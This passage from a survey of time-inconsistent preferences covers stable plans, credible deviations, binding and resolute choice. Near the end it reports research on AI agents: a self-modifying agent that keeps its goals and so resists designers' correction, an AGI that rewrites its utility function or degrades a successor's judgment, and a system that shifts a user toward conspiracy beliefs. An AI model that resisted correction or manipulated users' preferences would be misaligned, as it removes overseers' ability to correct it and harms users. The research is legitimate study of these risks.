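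Gul and Pesendorfer remove the jump differently, by letting the agent resist temptation at some loss of utility. At each date, the loss is α times the difference in temptation between the most tempting option and the one chosen. The agent picks the plan with the highest initial utility after subtracting these losses. A best plan exists because the agent is now maximising a single continuous function. In any given finite problem, if α is large enough, resisting is not worth the loss, and the agent chooses exactly as a consistent planner would. No finite set of observed choices can distinguish the two models.

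In the four-period example with α = 100, the formula leads the first self to choose γ = 0.502. The third self is then tempted to take γ by a margin of only 0.002, but resisting this temptation reduces the value of waiting from 1 to 0.8. For the second self, consuming 1 is now worth 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 1.4, which is no more than consuming 0.4 is worth, so the first self gets the outcome it wants. As α increases, the best γ approaches ½.

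This approximation is useful for predicting behaviour, but even if an agent with a single ranking has a best plan, selves with different aims might not all endorse it.

### Problems without a last date

An endless horizon can leave an agent without a stable plan even if its utilities never change. Suppose an agent can claim a prize on any day, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/(n + 1) if claimed on day n and nothing if never claimed. If a later self would claim the prize, today's self does better by waiting. So a self will claim it only if it expects that none of its successors would. But then its immediate successor would expect the same and would want to claim the prize. No plan is therefore step-wise stable, and randomising doesn't help, because any self that is willing to claim the prize gives its predecessor a reason to wait.

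The problem is that the value of claiming the prize approaches 1 as the agent waits longer, but waiting forever is worth 0. If the agent discounted distant rewards heavily enough, the prize would eventually stop being worth the wait.

Changing preferences cause a different problem. Suppose an agent can always put off a chore, and each self values doing it today at 2, tomorrow at 3, in two days at 1, and later or never at 0. If every self would do the chore, today's self would rather leave it until tomorrow. If no self would do it, today's self would rather do it now. So no plan that treats every day alike is stable unless it randomises. But a plan that depends on the date can be stable. If the agent does the chore only on even days, an odd-day self prefers to wait one day, and an even-day self prefers doing it now to waiting two days. Doing it only on odd days is equally stable, so the agent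 still has to choose between the two plans.

A randomised plan can treat every day alike. If each later self does the chore with probability p, waiting is worth

3p + 1 × (1 − p)p = 4p − p².

This equals 2, the value of acting today, when p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. No self can then gain by departing from the plan, but none would lose either, so the agent has no positive reason to act with exactly that probability.

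Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, prove a general existence result for consistent randomised plans. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a problem in which the chances of moving to each state depend only on the current state and act, and possibly on the date. Their processes have no last date and may have infinitely many states, as long as we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rewards may depend on which self is evaluating them, so the model covers many kinds of changing preference. Cao and Wang note that a consistent plan without randomising may not exist, even with finitely many states.

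Their method temporarily gives each self a bonus for randomising, equal to λ times the *entropy* of its choice, which measures how widely the self spreads probability over the acts. Each self then does best by giving each act a probability density proportional to e^(H/λ), where H is the act's immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. Acts with higher H are more likely, but a small change in H changes the probabilities only slightly.

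We can see the effect in the chore example, although Cao and Wang's own theorem requires a continuous range of acts. If we ignore bonuses for later randomising, the smoothed probability of doing the chore satisfies

p = 1 / (1 + e^((4p − p² − 2)/λ)).

As p rises from 0 to 1, waiting becomes more attractive, so the right-hand side falls continuously and must equal p somewhere. Without the bonus, the response jumps from certainly acting to certainly waiting without ever equaling p. The solution is about 0.54 when λ is 1 and about 0.575 when λ is 0.1, and it approaches 2 − √2 as λ shrinks to zero.

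Cao and Wang use a more powerful version of this argument, based on a theorem about continuous maps from a compact convex set to itself. They show that a stable plan exists for every positive λ, then let λ go to zero and prove that some sequence of these plans converges to a stable randomised plan for the original problem. The added randomness provides the continuity the proof needs, and the final plan doesn't depend on the agent receiving any bonus.

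The result requires that rewards grow with the state only within set limits. Their bound must also shrink fast enough with delay for the total to stay finite, which excludes the growing prize. The state must tend to drift back when it becomes very large, since otherwise expected rewards could grow without limit. Rewards and transition probabilities must change smoothly with the act, and the set of acts must not narrow to infinitely thin spikes, which keeps the entropy under control.

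Even if a stable plan exists, an agent may not settle on it by the obvious method, which is to guess what later selves will do, calculate the smoothed best response, treat that as the new guess and repeat. Cao and Wang prove that this method converges exponentially fast to a unique solution of the smoothed problem if discounting is strong enough. They also give a two-state example with weak discounting in which the method can end up alternating between two plans forever, although the smoothed problem has only one solution. A small λ brings the smoothed solution closer to a stable plan for the original problem, but it also weakens their guarantee of convergence.

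### Deciding when to stop

In some problems, the agent's only decision is whether to stop now or continue. Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, define a solution to these problems for any set of dates, whether finite, endless or continuous. They start with the latest possible date as the deadline and find the first moment at which the agent's current self strictly prefers stopping immediately to stopping at any later time still allowed. The agent will not continue past this moment, so they make it the new deadline and search again. They prove that repeating this as many times as necessary leads to a unique "sophisticated time". Their main technical assumption is that the agent's information doesn't jump immediately after a given moment.

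Repeating the rounds as long as necessary may mean continuing even after infinitely many of them. In one of Jin and Yang's examples, the rounds move the deadline from 3 to 2, then to 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on towards 1. Selves before time 1 are willing to continue as long as they can hope to stop after time 1. The agent rules out every such time only after infinitely many rounds, and then the self at time ½ wants to stop at once. One more round therefore moves the deadline from 1 to ½, where it stays. Jin and Yang show that these extra rounds are unnecessary for a broad class of problems with non-exponential discounting. The reward must be continuous and non-negative, with a technical limit on how large it can become. The agent must also discount a single long wait no more heavily than two shorter waits that add up to it, as the first section's agent does.

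This generality has a drawback. Unlike backward induction, Jin and Yang's method compares stopping now with every time before the deadline, including times at which no successor would stop. The difference matters for O'Donoghue and Rabin's report-writer, who has to miss a better film for each week the report is delayed. On each of the first three Saturdays, writing the report the following week looks better than writing it now. Jin and Yang's method therefore never brings the deadline forward, and the person writes the report on the fourth Saturday, just like the naive person. But if the self on the second Saturday foresaw this, it would write the report at once, as the sophisticated person does. The sophisticated time always exists, but it need not be step-wise stable.

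### Continuous time

When an agent can change course at any moment, the definition of step-wise stability no longer rules out bad plans. A self that controls only a single instant usually can't affect the outcome, so it gains nothing by departing from even a bad plan. Mathematicians therefore let each self depart for a short period of length h and study what happens as h shrinks to zero.

Possamaï and Rossato (2025) compare several proposed definitions of equilibrium in *Variance strikes back*. The most common is *weak equilibrium*, which considers a self that departs from the plan for a short period h. The gain from departing, divided by h, must not approach a positive number as h shrinks to zero. A plan can meet this condition even if the self would gain from every short departure. If the gain is h², for example, the gain per unit of time is h, which shrinks to zero. Possamaï and Rossato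 compare such a plan to a stationary point of a function, which need not be a maximum. *Strong equilibrium* excludes these plans by requiring that no sufficiently short departure brings any gain. This is closer to step-wise stability, but *Weak equilibria for time-inconsistent control* (2021) describes it as rather difficult to study.

Huang and Zhou introduced strong equilibrium in *Strong and Weak Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2018). Their agent controls the rates at which it moves among finitely many states over an infinite horizon, and they prove general existence results for both weak and strong equilibria in this setting. They also examine whether we could avoid the problem by solving versions with ever shorter time steps. Under a continuity assumption, the solutions converge to weak equilibria. In one example, however, the stable plans for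 these versions have only one limit, which is not a strong equilibrium because some self would gain by departing from it.

Outside that setting, strong equilibria may not exist. Possamaï and Rossato credit this result to He and Jiang, who proposed *regular equilibrium* in response. It is more demanding than weak equilibrium, but He and Jiang give a sufficient condition for the two to coincide. When that condition holds, a weak equilibrium gives more protection against departures than its definition guarantees. Without the condition, proving that a weak equilibrium exists does not show whether the agent's selves would keep to the plan.

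| Setting | What exists | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many options and dates | A step-wise stable plan | None beyond finiteness |
| Infinitely many options, no chance events | A step-wise stable plan, which may depend on past options | Compact histories, continuous utilities, lower hemicontinuous options |
| Four or more periods of continuous consumption, under Strotz's rule | In some problems, no plan that satisfies the rule | Continuous and increasing utilities, local preference for commitment, any closed set of options |
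| A large class of games with infinitely many options | An equilibrium with public randomising | All players observe the same random signal |
| A finite horizon, with plans based only on present circumstances | A consistent plan | A small amount of smooth uncertainty about production |
| No last date, states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on | A step-wise stable randomised plan | Limited rewards that fade with delay, states that drift back, smooth dependence on acts |
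| Stopping problems with any set of dates | A unique sophisticated time, not always step-wise stable | Information that doesn't jump immediately after a given moment |
| Continuous time, finitely many states, controlled rates of movement | Weak and strong equilibria | Huang and Zhou's conditions |
| Continuous time in general | Sometimes no strong equilibrium | Weak and regular equilibria coincide under an extra condition |

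## Plans that no self wants to replace

A problem may have several step-wise stable plans, and an agent who has found one may prefer another. Step-wise stability only ensures that no self gains by changing its own next act. But a self can also draw up a new plan and expect its successors to follow it, just as it expected them to follow the old one. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler (1992), in *Credible Equilibria in Games with Utilities Changing During the Play*, therefore think that Peleg and Yaari's equilibrium is too weak. It only rules out gains from a change by one self, but several selves of the same person can easily cooperate.

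### A chore with four timetables

Suppose that a chore costs the agent 1 on the day they do it. Each day of delay costs another 0.3, felt on the following day, and every self counts all later costs at half. Doing the chore now costs 1, and leaving it for k days costs

0.5(1 + 0.3k).

| Days until the agent does the chore | Cost to the present self |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.95 |
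| 4 | 1.10 |

A self will gladly wait up to three days, but it would rather do the chore at once than wait four.

If a step-wise stable plan that doesn't randomise schedules the chore for day 0, the self on day 0 will do it only if the next scheduled day is at least four days away. The next scheduled day can't be more than four days away, because the self on day 1 would then face a wait of at least four days and would do the chore on day 1 instead. So the scheduled days are exactly four apart. A plan that never schedules the chore isn't stable, because the losses from delay would grow without limit. That leaves four timetables, which differ only in where they start.

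Every self most prefers the timetable on which the next self does the chore, which gives a loss of 0.65. Switching to that timetable on a chore day reduces the loss by 0.35, and a self that is two or three days from a chore day also gains by switching. So if each self resets the timetable and trusts the next to keep to it, the agent never does the chore and loses 0.3 a day forever. This agent is more careful than an ordinary naive chooser, since no later self could improve on any of the new timetables by changing a single act. But each self wrongly expects that later selves won't reset the timetable too.

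### Leaving the chore to chance

The agent could instead do the chore with probability p each day. A self that waits today then expects to wait 1/p days in all, so waiting costs 0.5(1 + 0.3/p). This equals 1, the cost of acting now, when p = 0.3. Every self then expects a cost of 1 whether it acts or waits, so no self can gain by departing from this plan.

The random plan looks the same every day, so no self gains by restarting it. But under each of the four timetables, every self loses at most 1, and three selves in four lose less. The random plan is therefore revision-proof unless those timetables are credible replacements. If every step-wise stable plan counts as credible, the random plan fails, because any self would switch to the timetable on which its successor acts. The timetables fail for the same reason, so no plan is revision-proof.

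That test is too strict because it lets a self reject a plan in favour of one that the next self would also reject. We should count only replacements that later selves would keep, which again raises the problem of circularity.

### Credible deviations

Ferreira and colleagues escape the circle in finite problems. Their model allows for several players, each with a series of selves whose utilities may differ. A self can propose a deviation from the current plan by giving new instructions to some of its successors. The deviation is credible if it meets three conditions:

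1. The self that proposes it strictly prefers that everyone follow the new plan.
2. Each successor with new instructions strictly prefers, when its turn comes, to obey them rather than do what the old plan required, given that everyone else follows the new plan.
3. No later self of the same player has a credible deviation from the new plan.

A plan is a *credible equilibrium* if no self has a credible deviation from it. The third condition uses the term it helps define, but only for later selves, so we can again work backwards from the last self.

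We can apply this to the chore by adding a deadline, so that the agent must do it on day 10 if it hasn't already. The selves on days 7, 8 and 9 will wait, but the self on day 6 will act, because waiting four days would cost it 1.1. By the same reasoning, the self on day 2 will act. It would like to leave the chore to the self on day 3, but that self would rather wait for day 6, at a cost of 0.95. The self on day 2 could try to prevent this by also moving the chore from day 6 to day 7, but the self on day 7 would rather wait for the deadline.

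Without a deadline, there is always a later chore day to move, so all four timetables are stable. A deadline selects one of them, but the choice seems arbitrary. If the deadline were day 11, the agent would do the chore on day 3 instead of day 2, and extending the deadline one day at a time would cycle the agent through all four timetables.

Ferreira and colleagues prove that a credible equilibrium exists in every finite game in which players remember their own earlier choices and whatever they knew when they made them. They rely on Reinhard Selten's theorem that every such game has a *perfect equilibrium*, which is a limit of equilibria in which every self must choose each of its options with at least some small probability. Suppose a perfect equilibrium had a credible deviation, and consider the last self whose instructions change. Everyone after it would act as before, so it must strictly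 prefer the new act to the old one. But the small probabilities give every self some chance of having to choose, so this self would already have preferred the new act in the equilibria that approach the limit. The original plan therefore could not have been their limit.

In finite problems with a single agent, a simpler version of this argument shows that every step-wise stable plan is a credible equilibrium. Otherwise, the last self with new instructions would gain by changing its act while all later selves followed the old plan, which step-wise stability rules out. The result holds because the second condition requires strict preference. In the variant of the saver's problem where the second self values splitting and keeping the money equally, signing the deed is therefore part of a credible equilibrium, although the first self would prefer the split.

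Ferreira and colleagues accept this kind of result. In one of their examples, the current plan gives two selves a utility of 1 each. Another plan would give the earlier self 2 and the later self 4, but the later self could also get 4 by an act that leaves the earlier self with nothing. The earlier self therefore has no credible deviation, although both selves would do better under the other plan.

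They also consider an "optimistic" variant that drops the second condition, so that indifferent selves follow new instructions. For a single agent, this is close to revision-proofness as defined earlier, and it rules out the saver's deed when the second self is indifferent. But some games have no solution under this variant. In their example, a later self plays matching pennies with another player, where one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses each side with probability ½, so the later self is indifferent between the sides. An earlier self that prefers one side can tell the later self to choose it, which upsets the equilibrium.

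Neither version protects a later self from an earlier one. In another of their examples, the current plan gives the later self 7 and a deviation gives it 5. But once the earlier self has deviated, the later self's only alternative is worth 4, so it accepts the deviation. This makes the deviation credible, so the plan the later self prefers fails the test. A later self may therefore wish an earlier self had never adopted a plan, even if no self can replace it.

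### Requiring the same value at every history

If there is no last self, we need another way to decide which rivals count. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Reconsideration-proofness*, proposed one for problems with an infinite horizon. As Nozawa (2015) explains in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, a reconsideration-proof plan must meet three conditions:

- It is step-wise stable.
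- It has the same value for the self that is choosing, whatever has happened so far.
- No other plan that meets the first two conditions has a higher value.

The second condition makes sense if every self faces the same options and values its own future in the same way. If the plan were worth less after one history than after another, a self with the worse history could proceed as if it had the better one. The definition is not circular, because we can check the first two conditions without knowing which plans are credible.

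In the chore example, we apply the conditions to every day on which the chore is still undone. The timetables fail because their disutility varies between 0.65 and 1. The random plan gives every self a disutility of 1. No stable plan can give every self the same lower disutility, because every self would then strictly prefer waiting to acting, and no self would ever do the chore. The random plan is therefore reconsideration-proof, even though a timetable would leave most selves better off and none worse off.

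The definition works in the agent's favour in one of Nozawa's examples, which we can read as a story about indulgence. Each self chooses an amount between 0 and 1, and the payoff in each period is x − 2x′, where x is the amount chosen in that period and x′ the amount chosen in the next. Each self sums these payoffs from its own period on, discounting later ones, so it wants to indulge fully and wants all its successors to abstain.

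If every self chooses 1 regardless of the past, the plan is stable but the payoff is −1 in every period. If instead every self chooses half of what its predecessor chose, a self that chooses x gets x − 2(x/2) = 0, and all later payoffs are also 0. No self can gain by choosing a different amount, because its successor will adjust to cancel the gain. No plan can give every self the same positive value V, because the payoff would then have to be V in every period. Each self would need to choose (x − V)/2 after its predecessor chose x, and these amounts would soon be negative. The halving rule is therefore reconsideration-proof, and it is better for every self than always choosing 1.

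Nozawa gives a method for finding such plans rather than a general proof that they exist. It covers problems in which, as here, each period's payoff depends only on the present act and the next one. A stable plan with the constant value V exists if and only if, for every act x, some next act meets two requirements. It must keep the payoff from x at or below V, so that no self gains by departing from the plan, and it must start a path that pays exactly V in every period. The method is to find the highest V that satisfies this condition.

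The same-value condition does not suit problems in which circumstances change. O'Donoghue and Rabin's report-writer must miss a film worth 13 if the report is still unwritten on the last Saturday, but on the first Saturday can limit the loss to 3, so no stable plan could have the same value on both days.

### Sorting all the plans at once

Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, takes a different approach, based on the theory of social situations developed by the economist Joseph Greenberg. He treats one person's planning and the renegotiation of agreements between several people as instances of the same problem. Frug and Gavan (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon*, set out a version of the idea, whose logic goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. At every point of choice, we divide the plans into credible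 and non-credible ones. Stated for a single agent, the division must have two properties:

- *Internal stability*: a credible plan never leads to a point where the self prefers another plan that is credible there.
- *External stability*: every non-credible plan does lead to such a point.

Asheim compares all possible paths in this way, whereas Frug and Gavan compare only equilibria.

These properties are like an equation with the unknown on both sides, so we can't use them to work out which plans are credible one at a time, as backward induction does. Such an equation can have one solution, several or none. Treating the properties this way answers the objection that they are circular, but it means we have to prove that a solution exists.

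The chore problem has at least four solutions. Each treats one timetable, such as chores on days 0, 4, 8 and so on, as the only credible plan on every day. Internal stability holds because that timetable has no credible rival. External stability holds because any other timetable eventually reaches one of its own chore days, when the self would lose 1 by doing the chore but at most 0.95 by returning to the credible timetable and waiting one, two or three days. The random plan is also ruled out, since it may leave the chore undone until a day when the self would lose less than 1 by returning to the timetable.

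This explains how the agent could resist resetting the timetable. The self on day 4 would like to leave the chore until day 5, but it knows that the self on day 5 would return to the credible timetable and wait until day 8. Putting off the chore would therefore mean a four-day wait, with a loss of 1.1, so the self on day 4 does it at once.

No division that meets both conditions can count the random plan as credible. If the random plan were credible, no self could have a credible plan that cost less than 1, because that self would switch to the cheaper plan. But no timetable ever costs any self more than 1, so nothing would rule the timetables out, and they would have to be credible too. Most selves would then have a credible plan that cost less than 1, which is a contradiction.

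| Rivals that count as credible | Timetables | Random plan |
|---|---|---|
| Every step-wise stable plan | All fail | Fails |
| Stable plans with the same value every day, as Kocherlakota requires | All fail | Passes |
| One timetable, chosen in advance, as Asheim's approach allows | The chosen one passes | Fails |

Asheim's approach gives the agent a better plan than Kocherlakota's, but only if the agent treats some days as special when nothing about the chore sets them apart. Suppose we rule this out by requiring that a plan which is credible today also be credible tomorrow, with all its dates moved forward by one day. Then no division of the stable plans has both properties. A credible plan could not cost any self less than 1, because some later self would bear a cost of 1 to do the chore and would rather start the plan again. The timetable on which the chore falls tomorrow never costs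 any self more than 1, so no self could prefer a credible plan to it, and it would have to be credible too. But it costs today's self only 0.65, which is less than a credible plan can cost. Frug and Gavan note that Asheim found a similar difficulty in repeated games, where requiring the same standard at every stage may be inappropriate.

### How much the tests exclude

*Revision proofness* (Ales and Sleet, 2014) studies infinite games played by a dynasty, a series of players who succeed one another. It calls a strategy revision-proof if it is robust to joint deviations by several players. Some stable paths fail this test because the players keep to them only under the threat of moving to a path that is worse than some available alternative. When the time came to carry out the threat, the players could agree on the alternative instead.

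The chore timetable doesn't depend on such a threat. If a self skips its chore day, the chore waits four days, because each of the next three selves would rather leave it to the fourth. No group of selves could agree to bring the chore forward to one of those three days, because that day's self would refuse.

Ales and Sleet find that, in an important class of games, carefully choosing what happens after departures from stable paths can make many of those paths revision-proof, and sometimes all of them. This helps show that revision-proof plans exist, but it limits how much the test can help an agent choose among stable plans.

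Under Asheim's approach, there may be no consistent division at all. Frug and Gavan prove, again by working backwards, that one always exists in their model if the horizon is finite. They quote Asheim's remark that nobody had a counterexample to existence for consistent planning with finitely many acts and an infinite horizon. Their own counterexample involves two people with different information, so it doesn't settle the question for a single agent.

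In Frug and Gavan's example, an adviser gradually learns about some quantity and sends messages to a decision maker, who can act at once or wait. The adviser wants a slightly higher action than the decision maker would choose, so it can't always be trusted. In equilibrium, it can send at most one informative message, and both would prefer it to come later, when the adviser knows more. Suppose the equilibria could be consistently divided into credible and non-credible ones. The message would then arrive on the same date in every credible equilibrium. Both parties would prefer to wait one date longer, so something would have to rule that out. Frug and Gavan show that whatever ruled it out would also make a message on some later date credible, which contradicts the assumption.

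They restore existence in this example by assuming that people renegotiate only if at least one of them gains more than some amount ε. However small ε is, the benefit of waiting for a still later message eventually falls below it. This remedy is much less attractive for the chore if the standard of credibility has to be the same every day. A self on a chore day gains 0.35 by passing the chore to its successor, and that gain never shrinks. The selves would have to ignore gains of up to 0.35, more than a third of the chore's cost, and every stable plan would then count as credible.

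## Binding later selves and keeping resolutions

A plan can be poor even if no self wants to replace it. One example is the saver's plan to sign the deed, which takes the decision away from the second self. An earlier self can also try to change what its successor will want, or trust its successor to carry out a resolution willingly, even when another option has higher utility for the successor.

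### Removing later options

The philosopher Jon Elster analysed binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). According to Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), Elster thinks people bind themselves when they leave their later selves only some of the options those selves would otherwise have had. Verbeek finds this too narrow. In his example, Ulysses is an office worker who wants to go home to Penelope but knows he will change his mind when his friends, the Sirens, call to him from a bar. He could take another route, which removes an option. He could also go to a lecture, which removes the bar but adds new options, and this too seems to bind him. Or he could leave a large sum with a friend who may keep it if he enters the bar, which leaves every option open but makes one worse.

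A self gains by binding when it prefers the outcome it can enforce to the outcome it expects without binding. The saver's first self expects to get 0 by waiting, so it should sign at any fee that leaves the deed worth more than 0. But binding also stops the later self from responding to events. Suppose that, with probability e, an emergency arises in which even the first self would want to keep the money, valuing keeping it at 10 and the deed at 0. Signing is then worth 6(1 − e) and waiting is worth 10e, so the first self should wait if e is greater than 3/8.

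The second self need not ratify any of this, because the deed has the same effect whether or not it agrees. Binding can meet even the strictest of the four standards without the later self's approval. Suppose the deed cost nothing and was worth 10 to the first self and 0 to the second. The plan to sign, and to keep the money if the first self waits instead, would then be optimal for every self. The first self would get its best outcome by signing. The second would get its best outcome by keeping the money, but it would face that choice only if the first self had waited. Under this standard, a self's judgment matters only when that self has to choose, so an earlier self can meet the standard by leaving later selves no choice.

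### Rewriting later utilities

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that can change its own goals, such as a program with access to its own code. At each step t, the agent chooses an act and its utility function for the next step, then receives an observation. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later ones by a constant factor γ. In a second version, the agent directly chooses its next *policy*, the rule it will use to pick its next act.

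The agent's behaviour depends on how it calculates the value of an act:

Hedonistic: Q = E[u′ + γV(π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[u + γV(π)]

Realistic: Q = E[u + γV(π′)]

Here u and π are the agent's present utility function and policy, u′ and π′ are the ones it will have after the act, and V is the value of everything that follows. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utilities it will have then. The ignorant and realistic agents judge the whole future by their present utilities, but only the realistic agent takes into account that it will act differently after being modified.

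Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that is rewarded for winning and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its goals. If it is hedonistic, an optimal choice is to adopt a utility function that assigns 1 to everything, since this guarantees the maximum total of 1/(1 − γ), but it then no longer cares about chess. If it is ignorant, it is indifferent between rewriting itself and not, and may damage itself by accident. If it is realistic, it leaves its goals alone, because a successor that valued all moves equally would win fewer games.

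Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, every later policy it adopts will also select acts that are optimal by that function, at every point the agent actually reaches. The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a policy that would do worse than its original one after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, adopting this policy has a lower expected value than keeping the original, so an agent that chooses optimally will not adopt it. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties, and still allows harmless changes such as faster code.

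The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and that nobody else can modify the agent. It also assumes that a modification doesn't in itself change the agent's utilities or the observations it expects. But the model lets the agent make any modification at any time, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain its restraint.

Everitt and colleagues point out that this restraint can be a fault. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goals, it will resist correction, and if its utility function changes as it learns what is valuable, it will want to stop learning. It treats every such change as drift, like the woman who should commit to a year abroad because she expects advertisements to sway her. To benefit from learning, it would need a single utility function that already took later evidence into account.

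The hedonistic agent has the opposite fault. It adds up numbers from different utility functions as if they were on the same scale, and gives no weight to what it wants now. Pettigrew also compares how much different later selves would value their own outcomes, but he counts present utilities too, which gives his agent a reason not to become someone who would be satisfied no matter what happens.

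*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an artificial agent that, like the agent in the first section, weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday, a reward of 16 due on Tuesday is worth 8 to it, and a reward of 30 due on Wednesday is worth 10. On Tuesday, they will be worth 16 and 15, so it will prefer the smaller reward. To get the larger one, the agent has to rewrite its utility function on Monday. If it changes the weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the rewrite, its successor will still value the rewards at 8 and 10 on Tuesday.

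Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not do this. Its makers may have prevented such changes, for instance, or it may find another way to control its successor. It could make the successor less intelligent or less informed, so that the successor sees that the agent was better able to judge and follows the old plan. The successor would then ratify the plan, but only because the agent had sabotaged the successor's ability to judge.

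An outsider can produce the same kind of endorsement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose preferences an AI system should serve when its acts can change what a user wants. They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal by every reward function the user might come to have. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes now but would welcome once he believed them. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, it will convert him whenever there are more than two steps, because a single loss of 100 leads to a gain of 100 at every later step. If it uses only his initial preferences, it will leave him alone, but it would also keep showing conspiracy theories to him if he had believed them from the start. Carroll and colleagues compare eight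 objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious, in many settings preventing the system from acting.

### The argument for resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that an agent can avoid the losses of binding by adopting a plan and then carrying it out. He called this resolute choice. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, compares it with its rivals using three conditions that McClennen formulated:

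- *Dynamic consistency*: if a plan is acceptable at the outset, the rest of it is still acceptable when the agent comes to carry it out.
- *Coincidence*: the agent plans for the same outcome whether it has to make one choice or several.
- *Separability*: the rest of a plan is acceptable if and only if it would be acceptable as a brand new plan.

If the saver's first self could settle everything in one choice, it would choose the gift. So no procedure can satisfy all three conditions.

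| Procedure | What the saver does | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive choice | Waits, meaning to give, and then keeps the money | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated choice | Signs the deed | Coincidence |
| Resolute choice | Waits and gives the money | Separability |

McClennen saw resolute choice as more cooperative than the last row suggests, where it looks like obedience to the first self. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, quotes his description of it as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". Piper explains in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that the agent must be able to defend the plan both when making it and when acting on it, because coordination saves resources that the agent values at both times. The lawyer's fee seems to be such a resource.

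Verbeek notes that McClennen claims an advantage for resolute choice only when the earlier and later selves agree on what is best. The saver's selves don't agree on that, but they do agree that the gift and the split are both better than the deed. We can use this weaker agreement to apply his argument to the saver:

1. If the first self expects the second to follow its own utilities, it will sign the deed, and the second self will get −1.
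2. If the first self expects the second to carry out a resolution to split the money, it will wait, and both will get 7. With a resolution to give everything, the first will get 10 and the second 0.
3. The first self can tell whether its successor will carry out such a resolution.
4. So both selves do better if the saver is an agent who carries out such resolutions.
5. If a procedure makes both selves better off, it is rational to have it.
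6. If it is rational to have a procedure, it is rational to act on it when the time comes.
7. So once the first self has waited, it is rational for the second to carry out the resolution.

The fourth step of the argument works only if the first self can bind its successor but loses something by doing so. If the deed is worth d to the first self, the split is better than the deed for that self only if d is less than 7, and the gift only if d is less than 10. If the first self could bind its successor without loss, it would gain nothing by trusting it. If it couldn't bind its successor at all, the second self would have no reason to want its trust, because the first would have to wait anyway. Even when the step works, the argument doesn't settle which resolution to adopt, since the first self prefers the gift and the second prefers the split.

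### From a good procedure to a rational act

The sixth step is the hardest to defend. Once the first self has waited, the second can no longer end up with −1, and it does best by keeping the money. The second self already has the first self's trust and can't lose it retroactively, even if an agent who reasons like this would not have earned it. Jeffrey's original decision theory, which treats acts as evidence, doesn't support the step either. Keeping the money might have been evidence that the first self would sign, but the second self knows that the first didn't.

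Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates this step. A millionaire will pay you a million dollars if you now form the intention to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day or two. You don't have to drink it to get the money. An agent who carries out such intentions can get the million, but drinking the toxin when the time comes only makes the agent ill. Verbeek observes that having the procedure is profitable in this case, apart from any good that comes of the acts it selects.

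David Gauthier defended the sixth step in general. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh 1992) reports his view that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt. This implies that the leader in Kavka's deterrence case should retaliate if deterrence fails, even though retaliating only adds to the harm. Someone who finds that hard to accept could limit the sixth step to cases in which carrying out the resolution leaves the agent better off than never having made it. This would allow the saver's split, since 7 is more than −1, but rule out retaliation. However, the restriction doesn't explain why the second self should care about the −1 it has already escaped.

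David Velleman objects to the fifth step. As Verbeek explains, Velleman thinks choosing a procedure for its success is itself a practical choice, which the correct procedure should govern, so the argument begs the question. He thinks we discover which procedure is correct by theoretical reasoning, much as we discover which ways of forming beliefs are reasonable. A rational procedure for planning can lead to a bad outcome, just as a reasonable way of forming beliefs can lead to a false belief.

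Gauthier rejects this analogy. Someone living under Stalin might see that they would be better off believing whatever the party claimed, even though the evidence was against it. But nobody, he argues, can see at the time of acting that an act will make their life go better and still regard it as irrational on that account. Verbeek replies that this is the wrong comparison, because success is to action what truth is to belief, and nobody can recognise that a claim is true while regarding belief in it as irrational. Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a procedure to be rational, although we should not keep using one we believe will fail.

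He also thinks success alone can't determine the right procedure when preferences shift, because people with the same pattern of preferences may need different procedures. One of his examples is a person who knows nothing about how likely three events are and wants to minimise her greatest possible regret. She can take lottery B now or wait and choose between A and C.

| Lottery | Prize in event 1 | Prize in event 2 | Prize in event 3 | Greatest regret among all three | Greatest regret between A and C |
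|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | n/a |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

An agent's regret in each event is the gap between the prize she gets and the best prize she could have had. Lottery A is best when she compares A, B and C, but C is best once B is gone. Verbeek thinks she should still choose A, because she cares about what she could have had, and she could have had B. Resolve suits her because she still evaluates the lotteries by the same standard.

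A potential addict may have the same pattern of preferences, but he should be sophisticated and never start, because he lacks the willpower to stop. Mark, a boy who finds girls repellent but expects this to change, should be naive. He could enrol in an all-male military school to protect his present preferences, but Verbeek thinks he should do nothing and let them change.

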